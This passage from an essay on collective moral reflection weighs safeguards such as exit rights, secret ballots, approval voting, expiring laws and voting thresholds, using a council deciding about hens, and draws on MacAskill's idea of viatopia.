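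Freedom to leave gives people a way out of ideological capture if they can afford to move and know what life is like elsewhere. But people may move for reasons unrelated to which society is best, and farm animals can't choose to leave. Suppose one community pays more for eggs so that its hens can live well. If 2% of its members leave for a cheaper community each year, and 1% of the cheaper community's members move the other way, the kinder community eventually has a third of the population, although nobody has decided that hens don't matter.

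Exit can also make the original council more uniform. If 30 of 100 councillors have doubts about its policy and 20 of them leave, the share of doubters falls to 12.5%.

Secret ballots protect people who stay. If councillors vote privately before they discuss a question, they can't copy earlier voters or please colleagues by hiding their views. Studies of AI agents that propose scientific ideas in groups offer some related evidence. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that groups preserved more variety, with only modest differences in quality, when agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's or were divided into isolated subgroups. The study did not measure whether the groups reached true conclusions.

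One drawback of secrecy is that a councillor who owns cattle can vote for her own interests without having to justify it. The council could publish anonymous reasons with the votes, which would at least let others check the arguments.

The method of counting votes can also change which option wins. Suppose 40 councillors want farms with cages, 35 want no farms and 25 want farms without cages. If each votes for one option, farms with cages win with 40 votes. If councillors may approve of more than one option, and those who want no farms also approve of farms without cages, farms without cages win by 60 to 40. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, recommends considering such methods when people create new institutions. Voting rules are hard to change later because changing them shifts the balance of power.

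### Conclusions that expire

A council that can't be sure it is right could make its conclusions temporary. In the same essay, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a fixed period unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

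A calendar date may be the wrong limit for laws that bind digital minds. A 20-year law would last 20,000 subjective years for minds that run a thousand times faster than humans. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

Scheduled reviews help only if people correct mistakes more often than they introduce them. Suppose that at each review the council has a 10% chance of replacing a bad law on hens with a good one, and a 5% chance of doing the reverse. In the long run, it has the good law about two thirds of the time. If it then has to make an irreversible choice, it has about a one in three chance of making it under the bad law.

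Letting rules expire can also favour one side. If a ban on sending hen farms to other planets lapses whenever the council fails to agree, farmers who want to send them only have to block agreement. Once the farms are out of reach, renewing the ban won't bring them back. The council therefore needs to reverse the default for irreversible acts, so that nobody may settle a planet without fresh approval. MacAskill similarly suggests delaying space settlement, or making travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement.

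One reader of his viatopia essay proposed going further and keeping every answer provisional forever. This would prevent a society from committing itself to a mistaken ideal, but it could also prevent the society from acting on a correct one. For example, if filling other planets with happy animals would be good, a council that never felt ready to do it would lose all of that value.

### Viatopia

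Temporary laws are one part of a larger goal that MacAskill calls viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He defines it more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which is an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60% chance of a future 90% as good as that outcome, and a 40% chance of a future worth nothing, would qualify because its expected value is 54% of the best feasible outcome's.

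The long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill no longer wants to assume that the reflection must last long, because very advanced AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a few years.

He compares viatopia to a teenager's education, which is useful even if she doesn't yet know what she wants to do. Wealth, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and an ability to avoid war would similarly help a society pursue almost any goal. For good deliberation, he adds, people should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, and many futures should remain possible. The structures that protect these conditions should also be hard to overturn.

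The last two conditions are in tension, because a structure that nobody can overturn rules out every future without that structure. The condition about better arguments also describes success more than it explains how to achieve it.

*How to Make the Future Better* has more practical suggestions, though MacAskill warns that many of them may be misguided or even harmful. He wants developers to build AI systems for checking facts, forecasting and advising governments sooner than they otherwise would. An independent agency could rate AI models on whether their arguments are sound, their answers make uncertainty clear and their users come away with a better understanding. He thinks society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. But if most councillors used the same few AI advisers, they could all make the same mistakes, and a rating agency might miss mistakes it shared.

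### Weak and strong safeguards

Every safeguard reflects some values, because someone has to decide what counts as manipulation, who gets a vote and which arguments are sound. People whose values have become corrupt can get around or remove a weak safeguard, while a strong one locks in its designers' values, including their mistakes.

A voting threshold illustrates the problem. Suppose that, on average, 65% of the council supports proposals that would improve its values and 50% supports proposals that would corrupt them, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for each kind.

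| Support required | Improvements that pass | Corruptions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 50% |
| Two thirds | 43% | 5% |
| 80% | 7% | 0.1% |

The 80% rule protects the council's values well if they are already good, but if the founders were wrong about hens, it blocks 93% of the proposals that would correct those values. To choose the best threshold, the council would have to know how good its present values are, which is part of what it is trying to find out by reflecting.

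Other safeguards, including the checkpoints and parallel branches that a council of digital minds could use, have the same difficulty in different forms:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Risk if it is weak | Risk if it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing shares first | Competition rewards values that win | Rivals keep fighting while they reflect | Groups keep their power however badly they reason |
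| Rival views and reserved research | Early agreement on a mistake | Everyone abandons the same view | People never agree |
| Protected dissent | Social pressure, ideological capture | Critics stay silent | Paid doubters delay every decision |
| Freedom to leave | Ideological capture | Members can't afford to go | Communities lose their critics |
| Private voting | Cascades, preference falsification | Colleagues find out who voted for what | Nobody has to justify a selfish vote |
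| Expiry dates | Lock-in of early mistakes | Renewal becomes automatic | Good laws lapse |
| Checkpoints | Value drift, chains of approved changes | Nobody consults the earlier mind | The earlier mind blocks growth |
| Parallel branches | Order effects | Branches influence one another | People defer to a mistake the branches share |

One response is to protect the method of reflection more strongly than its conclusions. MacAskill makes a related point about designing AI systems, which is that a slightly wrong moral view is more likely to persist than a slightly wrong way of reasoning about morality, which might correct itself. The council could make it very hard to abolish free criticism, honest vote counting and the right to leave, but easy to change its verdict on hens.

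This reduces the problem, because people with very different views about hens could accept the same protections. But the method isn't neutral. It gives hens no vote, and a religious community that thinks doubt endangers souls would object to guaranteeing free criticism. The rules may also contain unnoticed mistakes, so later councils need the power to amend them, but a corrupt council could use that power to abolish them.
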